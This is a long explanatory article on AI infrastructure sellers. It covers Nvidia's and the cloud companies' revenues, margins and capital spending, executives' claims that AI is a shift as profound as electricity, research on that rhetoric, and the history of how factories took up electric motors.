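# How AI infrastructure sellers describe AI: the "profound shift" claim and the picks-and-shovels analogy

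## Who sells AI infrastructure and what they earn from it

AI infrastructure sellers supply the chips, memory, networking gear, data centres, cloud computing and electric power that artificial intelligence runs on. The most prominent is Nvidia, an American company that designs the chips that do much of the world's AI calculation. The largest cloud sellers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing from their own data centres.

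Executives at AI infrastructure companies often describe AI as a change on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolution. Investors and commentators add the picks-and-shovels argument, that in a boom it is safer to supply the participants, or invest in their suppliers, than to participate. The name comes from the nineteenth-century gold rushes, when merchants sold tools to miners who might or might not find gold. Judging either idea requires knowing who sells what to whom and what each has earned so far.

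### The layers of the business

Chip makers are at the bottom of the supply chain. Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, a chip that carries out thousands of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs these chips and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that holds a model's numbers close to the processor, and firms such as Broadcom and Arista make parts of the network through which thousands of processors work on one job. Memory has become a noticeable cost. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors that about three quarters of the company's latest quarterly spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and that the total included higher prices for memory and storage.

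The next layer up consists of the hyperscalers, the few cloud companies that build data centres on the largest scale. They buy chips in bulk, install them and rent out the computing power. In the quarter to 30 September 2026, Amazon Web Services had sales of $45.98 billion, up 39.3% from a year earlier (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, took in $33.17 billion, up 48%. Microsoft had never before given that figure in dollars (格隆汇, 2026, *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*). Google Cloud grew fastest, by 103% to $30.7 billion (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). All three totals include ordinary storage and databases, so they overstate what AI alone brings in.

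Smaller companies called neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, mainly rent out GPUs. Oracle, an older software company, has moved into the same business. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, argues that the big clouds have an edge because customers that spend more on AI also spend more on related storage, networking and general computing. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of cloud companies' spending, reads this as a sarcastic "good luck" to the neoclouds, which have fewer of those other services to sell.

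Data-centre owners and electricity suppliers also earn money from AI infrastructure. Cloud companies own many of their data centres and lease others. Meta, the owner of Facebook, holds a 20% share of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and Fitzgerald notes that it will pay to lease the sites once they open in 2028 and 2029. The other owners of such projects earn rent, and utilities and power-plant operators earn money for every hour the machines run.

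The model developers, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the layer above the cloud providers. They rent or own computing capacity, use it to train AI models and sell access to those models. The firms and people who use AI are the top layer, and they may pay a flat subscription, pay by use, or both. Microsoft charges businesses per user for its Copilot assistant and also sells credits for heavier work. The number of Copilot customers who use credits rose by more than 75% in one quarter, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026).

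Most of the large companies operate in more than one layer. Google rents out Nvidia's GPUs and also competes with Nvidia by making its own AI chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Until recently customers could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. Haranas reports that Google now sells whole TPU systems for customers to run in their own data centres, and that it has more than 100 significant TPU customers. Amazon intends to do the same with its Trainium chips at the end of 2027, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). Microsoft sells computing through Azure, buys capacity from other providers when its own runs short, and develops its own models. Anthropic and OpenAI are among the largest buyers of computing, and they sell models both directly and through the clouds that supply them. Some of the clouds have also invested in the developers that rent from them. Anthropic has agreed to buy computing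 from companies including SpaceX, a direct rival whose AI division makes the Grok models.

### Nvidia's results and the path of one dollar

Nvidia earns more from AI infrastructure than any other supplier. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, up 103% in a year, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. Its gross margin was 74.8%, meaning that about 25 cents of each dollar of revenue covered the direct costs of manufacturing, memory and assembly. Another 8 cents went on research, salaries and other running costs, leaving about 67 cents as operating profit. After tax and other items, net income was $65.3 billion, or 56 cents on the dollar.

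Margins this high are rare among companies that sell physical goods. Microsoft's cloud business had a gross margin of 68% in the quarter to September 2025, down from 71% a year before, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*, even though that business includes a lot of software, which costs little to copy. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.12 billion on sales of $30.7 billion in the latest quarter, a margin of 36%, which is a little over half of Nvidia's. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and then also its interim chief executive, forecast revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter and growth of 75% for the fiscal year that ends in January 2028.

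At the top layer, customers usually buy tokens, the units of text or other data that a model reads and writes. In English, a token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Model developers typically set prices per million tokens. Google's interface for outside software handles nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier, according to Rijo (2026), *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. That is about 46 trillion a day.

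Suppose a law firm spends one dollar on tokens to have a model review contracts. The model developer uses part of the dollar to pay its researchers and sales staff and, say, 60 cents to pay a cloud company for computing. If the cloud company earns Google Cloud's average margin, it keeps about 22 of those 60 cents as operating profit and spends the other 38 on electricity, buildings, staff and equipment. If 20 of those 38 cents pay for Nvidia hardware, then at Nvidia's margins about 5 cents go to TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers, between 1 and 2 cents cover Nvidia's own running costs, and a little over 13 cents are operating profit.

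The 60 cents and 20 cents are round numbers for illustration. The true figures vary by customer, and a developer that rents on a vast scale will probably pay less than the average price. But the published margins do establish the difference in proportions. In this example, the cloud company keeps just over a third of what it receives and Nvidia keeps two thirds. A cloud company that uses its own chips keeps much of Nvidia's share, which partly explains why Google and Amazon have spent years designing them.

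### Why the spending comes first

The example leaves out timing. The cloud company buys the chip before the law firm pays its dollar, often by a year or more. Nvidia is paid at the start, while the cloud company earns its money back over years, a few cents at a time, if customers keep coming.

Companies record purchases of long-lived assets such as chips and buildings as capital expenditure, or capex, and spread the cost over the years the assets are in use. Alphabet, Google's parent company, told investors that about 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure in the latest quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years, and the other 35% on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Its capex for the quarter totalled $51.4 billion, so the servers and networking equipment cost roughly $33 billion. Spread evenly over six years,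 that cost lowers reported profit by only about $1.4 billion a quarter, although the full $33 billion is already committed.

Free cash flow corrects for this. It is the cash a business generates from operations minus its capital expenditure, so it counts the whole cost when the company pays. Over the twelve months to September 2026, according to 鲍, Amazon's operations generated $168.3 billion in cash, 29% more than the year before, but its free cash flow fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. The difference between its operating cash flow and free cash flow implies that Amazon spent around $211 billion on property and equipment.

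Profit and cash can move in opposite directions. In the latest quarter Alphabet's operating profit rose 30% to $40.6 billion, while its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion, with a European Commission fine and stock for TPU sales adding to the outflow. Net income can also be a poor measure of how well the cloud business is doing. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) traces the 24% fall in Alphabet's net income largely to its shareholdings in other companies, which lost $8.66 billion after a gain of $10.73 billion a year earlier.

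The four companies that spend most gave these figures in their reports for the quarter to 30 September 2026:

| Company | Capex in the quarter | Capex forecast for 2026 | Cloud revenue in the quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $220 billion | $46.0 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | $30.7 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about $170 billion | $33.2 billion |
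| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | – |
| Total | $210.2 billion | $720–740 billion | $109.9 billion |

Fitzgerald, who compiled the forecasts, puts the quarterly total 84% higher than a year earlier and thinks a combined total of $1 trillion is likely in 2027. He calculates that the four companies' twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209.1 billion to $62.4 billion in a year.

Amazon's and Microsoft's totals include equipment on long leases, and Microsoft's cash spending in the quarter was lower, at $39.4 billion. Amazon's 2026 forecast, up from $128 billion of spending in 2025, covers robots and satellites as well as AI, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Meta builds mainly for its own products, and Google's data centres run its search engine as well as its cloud, so it would be wrong to compare the whole $210 billion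 with $110 billion of cloud sales. The comparison is cleaner for AWS, because Amazon reports AWS's spending separately. AWS had $51.1 billion of capex and $46 billion of sales in a quarter. It can sensibly spend more than it sells while growing by 39% a year, but it needs the growth to continue. Jassy told investors that he expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

### What sellers know and what they stand to gain

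Forecasts like Jassy's are hard for outsiders to judge because the companies hold much of the evidence. Amazon can see how quickly customers fill each new batch of machines. Jassy told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up", but outsiders cannot inspect the records behind this claim. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) quotes Hood making a similar claim about Microsoft, "We still have demand that exceeds supply". Nvidia's engineers know what the next generation of chips will do before any economist can measure its effects.

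AI infrastructure sellers profit when others believe their claims about AI. Data centres bring in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and a company that expects AI to remake its industry will order more computing than one that expects a modest saving on paperwork. Cloud executives also have to persuade their own shareholders. On the call where he discussed Amazon's capital spending, Jassy called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity". Investors who accept that description will put up with negative free cash flow for longer.

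The sellers face different risks. Leaving aside its investments in customers, Nvidia is paid soon after it ships a chip, and disappointed customers would hurt it later by ordering less. Amazon and Alphabet have put their own cash into equipment that needs years to pay for itself. Their spending is fairly strong evidence that their executives believe what they say about AI, but weaker evidence that they are right, since companies can overbuild in good faith, particularly when each fears falling behind the others.

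Claims from AI infrastructure sellers are hard to weigh because the sellers know the technology well and also profit when others believe in it. Dismissing everything they say as advertising would discard real knowledge, and some of it may well turn out to be correct. Their financial claims are much easier to check than their broader predictions. Auditors examine revenue and capital expenditure, and anyone can compare last year's forecasts with this year's results, but company accounts can't show whether AI will change the economy as much as electricity did.

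## How companies describe AI as a profound shift

Executives at AI companies make their largest claims in interviews, speeches and letters to shareholders, where no auditor checks the wording. Listing these statements by date is still useful because it shows who was making such claims before there was much AI to sell.

### Pichai on fire and electricity

In January 2018, at a town-hall interview in San Francisco, Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, called AI "more profound than, I dunno, electricity or fire". Gizmodo reported the remark with some amusement, noting that AI's servers need electricity. According to Android Authority's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says artificial intelligence is like fire* (2018), he meant that AI is useful but calls for caution, and he reminded his audience that fire "kills people, too". On 24 January, he repeated the comparison at the World Economic Forum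 in Davos, without the "I dunno". The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence could be our saviour, according to the CEO of Google* (2018) quotes him calling AI "probably the most important thing humanity has ever worked on".

Pichai has repeated the claim many times since. In Davos in January 2020, he told reporters that AI was "more profound than fire or electricity" and, according to TechCentral, that its safety would need a global framework like the one for the climate. In July 2021 he added the internet to the comparison and called AI "the most profound technology that humanity will ever develop and work on", according to the BBC's *Google boss Sundar Pichai warns of threats to internet freedom*. At MIT in 2022, he said AI was "as important or more than fire and electricity", according to MIT Sloan. He repeated the stronger claim on American television in April 2023, and Prakash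 (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, noted that he had been saying it for five years.

In February 2026, Pichai told government leaders at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI was "the biggest platform shift of our lifetimes" (Pichai, 2026, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI*). People in the software business use "platform shift" for a change in the base on which they build products, such as the move from desktop computers to phones. Taken literally, that is a smaller claim than the one about fire. He also said that the benefits were "neither guaranteed nor automatic", and described Google's $15 billion investment in Indian infrastructure, which includes an AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam.

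Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2018 was about $25 billion, roughly an eighth of its forecast for 2026. Pichai's language barely changed while the spending grew, so he can't have invented the comparison to justify today's data centres. But Google already had AI to sell in 2018. Gizmodo noted that AI had been a big part of Google's pitch for the Pixel phones of 2016 and 2017.

### Huang's factories

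Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, prefers to describe AI in industrial terms. He calls a data centre full of Nvidia's chips an "AI factory", which takes in electricity and data and turns out tokens. When Nvidia announced its quarterly results in May 2024, he said that "the next industrial revolution has begun" and that companies and countries were building AI factories to make a new commodity, artificial intelligence.

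The word "factory" changes how a buyer thinks about the purchase. Most companies see a room of servers as a cost and try to keep it small, but a factory makes something to sell, and a manufacturer with more orders than it can fill builds another one. Huang has extended the idea by calculating what customers can expect to earn from his machines.

Huang's keynote at Nvidia's annual conference in March 2026 began with a video whose first line was "This is how intelligence is made," according to NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026). Huang then listed AI factories as a new platform alongside the company's software and computer systems. He said the AI factory was about to drive much of the global economy and that he expected $1 trillion of chip orders through 2027, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Quartz (2026) more sardonically described an AI economy with Nvidia "selling the factory floor". In June,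 Huang told the Associated Press that the world would spend trillions of dollars over ten years replacing the computers of the past sixty years. According to 虎嗅网's *黄仁勋：AI工业革命将重塑计算机产业并推动美国再工业化* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, he also linked AI to about 600,000 American jobs, many for electricians and construction workers, and said that earlier technological revolutions had never caused mass unemployment.

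Other sellers have adopted this vocabulary. In Webex's *The AI Factory*, the networking equipment maker Cisco advertised a conversation with Huang about a "new industrial stack" and factories that "manufacture intelligence at planetary scale".

Huang has made a separate pitch to governments for what he calls "sovereign AI". At a summit in Dubai in February 2024, he argued that every country should produce its own AI because a model absorbs the culture, history and common sense of the society whose data trains it. His argument raises serious concerns about language and dependence on foreign companies, and it also gives governments a reason to buy chips even where renting from an American cloud would be cheaper. In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that it was on course for more than $20 billion of sovereign AI revenue that year.

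Nvidia went further at its Washington conference on 1 December 2026, where Ian Buck, a vice-president, gave the keynote in place of Huang, who was answering questions in Congress. 陈 (2026), in *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心*, reports that Buck repeatedly used "Super Intelligence", a term the Trump administration promotes, and said that building it accounted for a quarter of American economic growth this year. NVIDIA (2026) wrote "SI" on its event page where one would expect "AI". Buck's figure is about construction, and economists count a new data centre as investment when a company builds it, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for the computing.

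Huang's statements are unusually influential in the industry. Parekh (2026), writing in the newsletter *AI* during Huang's brief absence from his job in November, describes him as AI's most effective spokesman and also the industry's leading investor and banker.

### Nadella, Jassy and Altman

When Microsoft announced an AI version of its Bing search engine in February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that AI "will fundamentally change every software category". In Davos in January 2026, he warned that the industry would lose the public's permission to use scarce energy to generate tokens if the tokens did not improve things like health, education and business performance.

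Andy Jassy usually compares AI with Amazon's own history. In his April 2024 letter to shareholders, he wrote that generative AI might be the largest technological change since the cloud, and perhaps since the internet. A year later he wrote that it would "reinvent virtually every customer experience we know". By October 2026 he was calling it a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, makes the largest claims of the three. In 2018, when he led the start-up investor Y Combinator, he compared AI with nuclear fission, a remark the blogger apicciano mentions alongside Pichai's. In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, he placed AI next in a series after the Stone Age, the agricultural age and the industrial age. He also argued that without enough infrastructure, AI would become a scarce resource that countries fight over and mostly rich people use. In June 2025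 he wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started".

Each of these men compares AI to something close to his own business. Huang sells equipment and talks about factories, Nadella talks about software, Jassy talks about the cloud, and Altman, who needs enormous amounts of computing, describes a historical age that depends on it. Both sincere people and salesmen would likely make such comparisons.

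### What such a sentence contains

Nobody has a scale for profundity, so "more profound than electricity" can mean at least four things. A listener could take it as a claim about capability (what AI systems can do), breadth of use, speed, or profit. A person can consistently believe some of these claims and reject the others, and different evidence bears on each.

Capability is the easiest to test because researchers can give a system a task and look at the result. The best evidence comes from tasks that the developer could not have prepared for and whose answers outsiders can check.

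In 2021, Pichai told the BBC he expected AI to play a foundational role "pretty much across every aspect of our lives", as quoted in a second Gizmodo article. User numbers are one measure of that breadth. OpenAI (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in *DevDay 2026 Recap*, and Google's Gemini app has more than a billion monthly users. Few technologies have spread so fast. But these totals count a person who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer whose team hands most of its programming to AI. To know how deeply people use AI, researchers have to ask what work people give it and what they would do without it.

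Most claims about how quickly AI will bring change can't be tested because they don't include a date. Pichai gave one in November 2025, when he told the BBC that AI would be able to perform "complex" tasks within 12 months (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Those 12 months have passed, and he was right about software and mathematics. AI agents now often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. But his forecast was about what AI would be able to do, not when it would affect the economy, and with electricity the gap between the two lasted decades.

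Pichai's sentence does not mention profit, but investors will often infer it. A profound technology need not make money for its inventors. Nobody profited from inventing fire, for example. If AI companies compete hard, most of the benefit may go to customers through lower prices. Company accounts are the right evidence of who profits, and so far they show Nvidia doing better from AI than the cloud companies that buy its chips.

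Evidence that AI can do remarkable things is a reason to expect wide use, a weaker reason to expect it soon, and hardly any reason to expect a particular supplier to keep the proceeds.

### What researchers find in the language

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Emilio Barkett of Columbia University studies how AI leaders make such claims persuasive (Barkett, 2026). He compares Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, which is about a thousand words long, with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of about ten thousand words that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in October 2024. Barkett uses critical discourse analysis, which involves reading closely for what a text includes and leaves out, and relating those choices to the writer's position. He also uses the idea of a "sociotechnical imaginary", a shared picture of a desirable future that institutions promote in public. The scholars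 Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea mainly to study governments.

Barkett finds the same four moves in both essays, including one he calls the self-exemption move. Amodei begins by explaining why he has avoided talking about AI's benefits, including a worry that company leaders who do so sound like propagandists or prophets. He then forecasts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. Altman makes a similar disclaimer in one sentence about risks.

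Barkett uses "teleological naturalization" to mean presenting AI as the next stage of history, so that it seems to arrive by itself. Altman does this when he describes a sequence of ages, and when he explains how AI came about by saying "deep learning worked", which leaves out the people who chose to fund it. Amodei writes that AI offers a quicker route to the democratic values humanity "was already headed" towards.

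"Qualified acknowledgment" means admitting a problem and then making it part of an optimistic story. Altman answers worries about lost jobs by saying that nobody wants to bring back the lamplighter's trade. Amodei engages more seriously, listing five things that limit how much extra intelligence can speed up progress, such as the pace of physical experiments and a shortage of data. Barkett credits the effort but objects that Amodei's estimates of the speed-up range from tenfold to a thousandfold and are not based on a model.

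The last move, "implicit indispensability", relies on omission, as neither essay discusses competitors, revenue or investors. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company, and readers are left with the impression that only firms like the author's can deliver the future described.

Barkett accepts that the two men may have been reassuring investors, imitating each other or responding to the same market, and that each of these could explain part of the resemblance. He thinks they can't explain all of it, because rivals with different attitudes to risk had good reason to sound different. This is the weakest part of his argument, because he read two essays of the same kind and had no comparison group, such as essays on AI by professors or by critics of the industry. An honest writer who correctly foresaw an enormous change would probably also mention history, admit risks and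 stress the benefits. Barkett says he is not arguing that Altman and Amodei are wrong, and he did not study how readers responded.

His categories only partly fit the infrastructure sellers. Pichai's 2018 remark about fire is a good example of qualified acknowledgment. Pichai's Delhi speech fits less well, since he named his company's investment and said the good outcome was not automatic. Huang is open about the commercial side, announcing an industrial revolution and his order book in the same speech.

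In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) study individual words. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, and they call it strategic when a speaker benefits from two of those meanings at once. They coin the term "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for using a word that has a narrow technical definition in a way that evokes its familiar meaning, while still being able to fall back on the technical definition if challenged.

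LaCroix and colleagues give "agent" as an example. In everyday speech, an agent has intentions and can bear responsibility, and Google describes AI agents as software that can reason, plan and pursue goals for users. In technical terms, they argue, an agentic system is a loop in which a program generates text, calls other software, stores the results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. "Reasoning" is another example. The researchers who popularised the word for language models meant that a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They left open whether the model was really reasoning, but used the word without that caution in their paper's title. LaCroix and colleagues add that nobody need intend to mislead, because a word that excites investors and journalists will spread whether or not its first users chose it for that reason.

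In a narrow sense, Nvidia's factory that makes "intelligence" is a building whose computers output tokens, and Nvidia's customers clearly run such buildings. But "intelligence" ordinarily means much more than that. "Super Intelligence" is an even bigger stretch, since researchers generally use the term for a system far better than the best humans at nearly everything, while Buck used it for the industry now building data centres.

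LaCroix and colleagues argue from chosen examples and do not measure how often such terms mislead anyone. Sciences that nobody accuses of hype also borrow everyday words. Physicists, for example, use "work" and "force" in their own senses. One of the paper's examples, "reasoning", has become weaker since the paper came out. When a model writes a correct proof that mathematicians had sought for decades, calling its steps "reasoning" no longer looks like much of an exaggeration.

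The complaint that companies use the name "AI" as a selling point is older than today's chatbots. In *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, Yarden Katz (2017) argued that technology companies had relabelled "big data" work as AI, hired the academics who did it and encouraged the belief that superhuman machines were close. He also argued that the systems rested on an old and narrow view of intelligence, far from human thought. His account of the relabelling may well be right, and companies did have an interest in making AI sound more powerful than it was in 2017. But his low estimate of the technology has aged badly, because the learning methods he criticised led to today's far more powerful systems.

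### Warnings of danger

A warning that AI could cause a catastrophe also implies that AI is important, since only a very powerful technology could do that. Elon Musk and Altman created OpenAI in 2015 to reduce an "existential threat" from AI, with over $1 billion in donations from technology executives and companies (Green, McNealy and colleagues, 2021, *Technology Ethics in Action*). Fear of AI was therefore helping to raise money for it before there were products to advertise.

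Critics have accused companies of using moral language for two nearly opposite purposes. One is to deflect criticism and resist regulation without changing their behaviour, which Green calls "ethics-washing". The other is to invite regulation that will hurt competitors, since a small company may struggle to pay for audits and lawyers that a large one can afford. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules, or the agency enforcing them, to its own advantage.

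In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law for the companies that build the most advanced models. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. Axios (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

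Sacks has a point about incentives. Anthropic already employs large safety teams and could meet such requirements more easily than a newcomer approaching the frontier. A delay could also suit a company that is ahead. But the burden would fall first on Anthropic and a few equally rich rivals, and small companies that build ordinary products would escape it. The waiting period would cost a leading company money, particularly one whose models already do much of its research. Binding law with a government veto is also very different from ethics-washing.

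People whose interests differ from the sellers' also treat AI as a profound shift. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 open letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown would hurt. Yoshua Bengio, a professor and one of the founders of modern AI, went further in October and urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading laboratories altogether, which seems unlikely to be an attempt to promote them. Before OpenAI had a product, the physicist Stephen Hawking was already warning that AI might destroy humanity.

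Infrastructure sellers mostly do not join in the warnings of doom. Huang told reporters in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and he promises jobs when he discusses the future of work. This fits his interests, since a slower race would mean fewer chip orders. If such warnings were simply the industry's best marketing, the company that profits most from the industry would probably use them more.

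Outsiders can also check some warnings. In April 2026 Anthropic limited a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing what it described as a leap in hacking ability. The announcement was a safety measure, but it was also very good publicity. The research group Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found less evidence that the model was better in practice at discovering flaws. Anthropic's warning was therefore largely accurate.

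### The case that the claim is true

Mathematics offers the clearest evidence about AI's capability, because a proof is right or wrong regardless of who benefits. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation, are different. This question is related to the better-known P versus NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), reports that both companies supplied versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. A sceptic can run that check without trusting the companies, but cannot do the same for Jassy's description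 of customer demand.

AI has also done long, laborious work. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how dozens of agents took 24 days to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof fills about 15,000 pages. Their work revealed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Axiom, Anthropic and OpenAI all have something to sell and choose which successes to announce, so testimony from academics is useful. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a solution to a decades-old problem about the cheapest way to connect a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", though researchers normally have good reason to claim ideas as their own. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment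 of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The paper argued that AI companies' race to solve famous problems was harming the field, but accepted that AI can now solve major ones.

Pichai had none of this in 2018. He was guessing, and he guessed well about AI's capabilities. But the proofs are much less direct evidence for his broader claim, because few jobs have answers that a computer can check.

Forecasters who sell neither chips nor models have also raised their expectations. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a research group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, reports that its forecasters all now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The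 forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. A group known for dramatic forecasts may gain attention by making more of them. The AI Futures Project also relies heavily on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, and outsiders can't directly observe that speedup.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have a reputation for scepticism about AI because they wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about products that do not work. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their view, the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on the technology itself.

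## The comparison with electricity and the delay before gains appear

AI executives' favorite comparison is with electricity, and it is one of the easiest to check because economists have closely studied how electricity spread through American factories. The history helps the executives in one respect, because factories used electric motors for more than thirty years before manufacturing productivity rose sharply. Small gains from AI in today's national statistics therefore would not prove that AI is a minor technology.

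### What makes a technology general-purpose

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, a concept the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out in 1995. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) summarises their criteria. Such a technology is pervasive, improves over time, and leads to complementary innovation, in which its users make further inventions around it. The electric motor met the last criterion because it let engineers design better factories, which saved far more than the motor's lower energy use did. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) quotes Bresnahan and Trajtenberg on this point and on the similar case of electronics firms, which build their own advances around each new generation of chip.

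AI passes the improvement test easily. Models struggled with school arithmetic a few years ago and now prove theorems that had been open for decades. AI probably passes on pervasiveness too, although that criterion is about how many industries use a technology in production, which user totals do not measure. The evidence for complementary innovation is strong in software and mathematics, where people have built new tools and working methods around the models, and weaker in fields such as construction or nursing. In 2018 Brynjolfsson and colleagues called AI only "potentially pervasive", which now looks too cautious.

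It is much easier for a technology to pass these tests than to be "more profound than electricity". David and Wright describe a list by Lipsey, Bekar and Carlaw that includes the waterwheel, railways, lasers and the internet. They worry that the concept is "getting out of hand", because history may be too short for so many separate revolutions. The criteria also don't show how large the gains will be or when they will arrive.

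### How factories took up electricity

A factory in the 1880s usually had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long steel shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to each machine. According to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), the whole network turned all day however few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work required.

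Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some firms moved to "group drive", in which several motors each turned a shorter shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel for power was only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of making most goods, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost.

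The larger gains came with "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, run cranes overhead where the shafts had been, and change one department without stopping the rest. Factories could be built with a single storey and lighter walls. Devine quotes the head of a locomotive works who said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power.

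Devine's figures, with David and Wright's for motors in 1919, show how long this took:

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive power | Output per hour worked (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Output per hour in American manufacturing rose 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and 72% in the next ten. For forty years manufacturers added capital faster than output, and by 1919 each unit of capital produced about half as much as in 1879, which may interest investors in cloud companies. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital combined, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades and then by more than 5% a year in the 1920s.

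The economic historian Paul David, who made this delay famous, argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that manufacturers had sensible reasons to wait. Their old plants still worked, and scrapping them to save on shafting made no sense. Firms that added motors to old shafts paid for both systems. Architects and engineers had to learn to design electric factories one site at a time. Electricity from utilities also stayed fairly expensive until about 1914 to 1917.

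Electricity explains only part of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. David attributed roughly half of it to the growth in electric motors. David and Wright add that mass immigration from Europe had ended, and that industrial wages, adjusted for prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganise. But productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to most of manufacturing rather than a few lucky inventions.

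The companies that sold electrical equipment were the infrastructure sellers of their day, and Devine describes how their pitch changed. An engineer at the Crocker-Wheeler Electric Company admitted that many factories had bought its equipment because the company promised to cut their coal bills by 20 to 60%. The factories then found other, larger savings that nobody had promised. The sellers were right that factories should buy motors, although they had an interest in the claim and gave the wrong main reason for it.

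### Evidence that some gains came early

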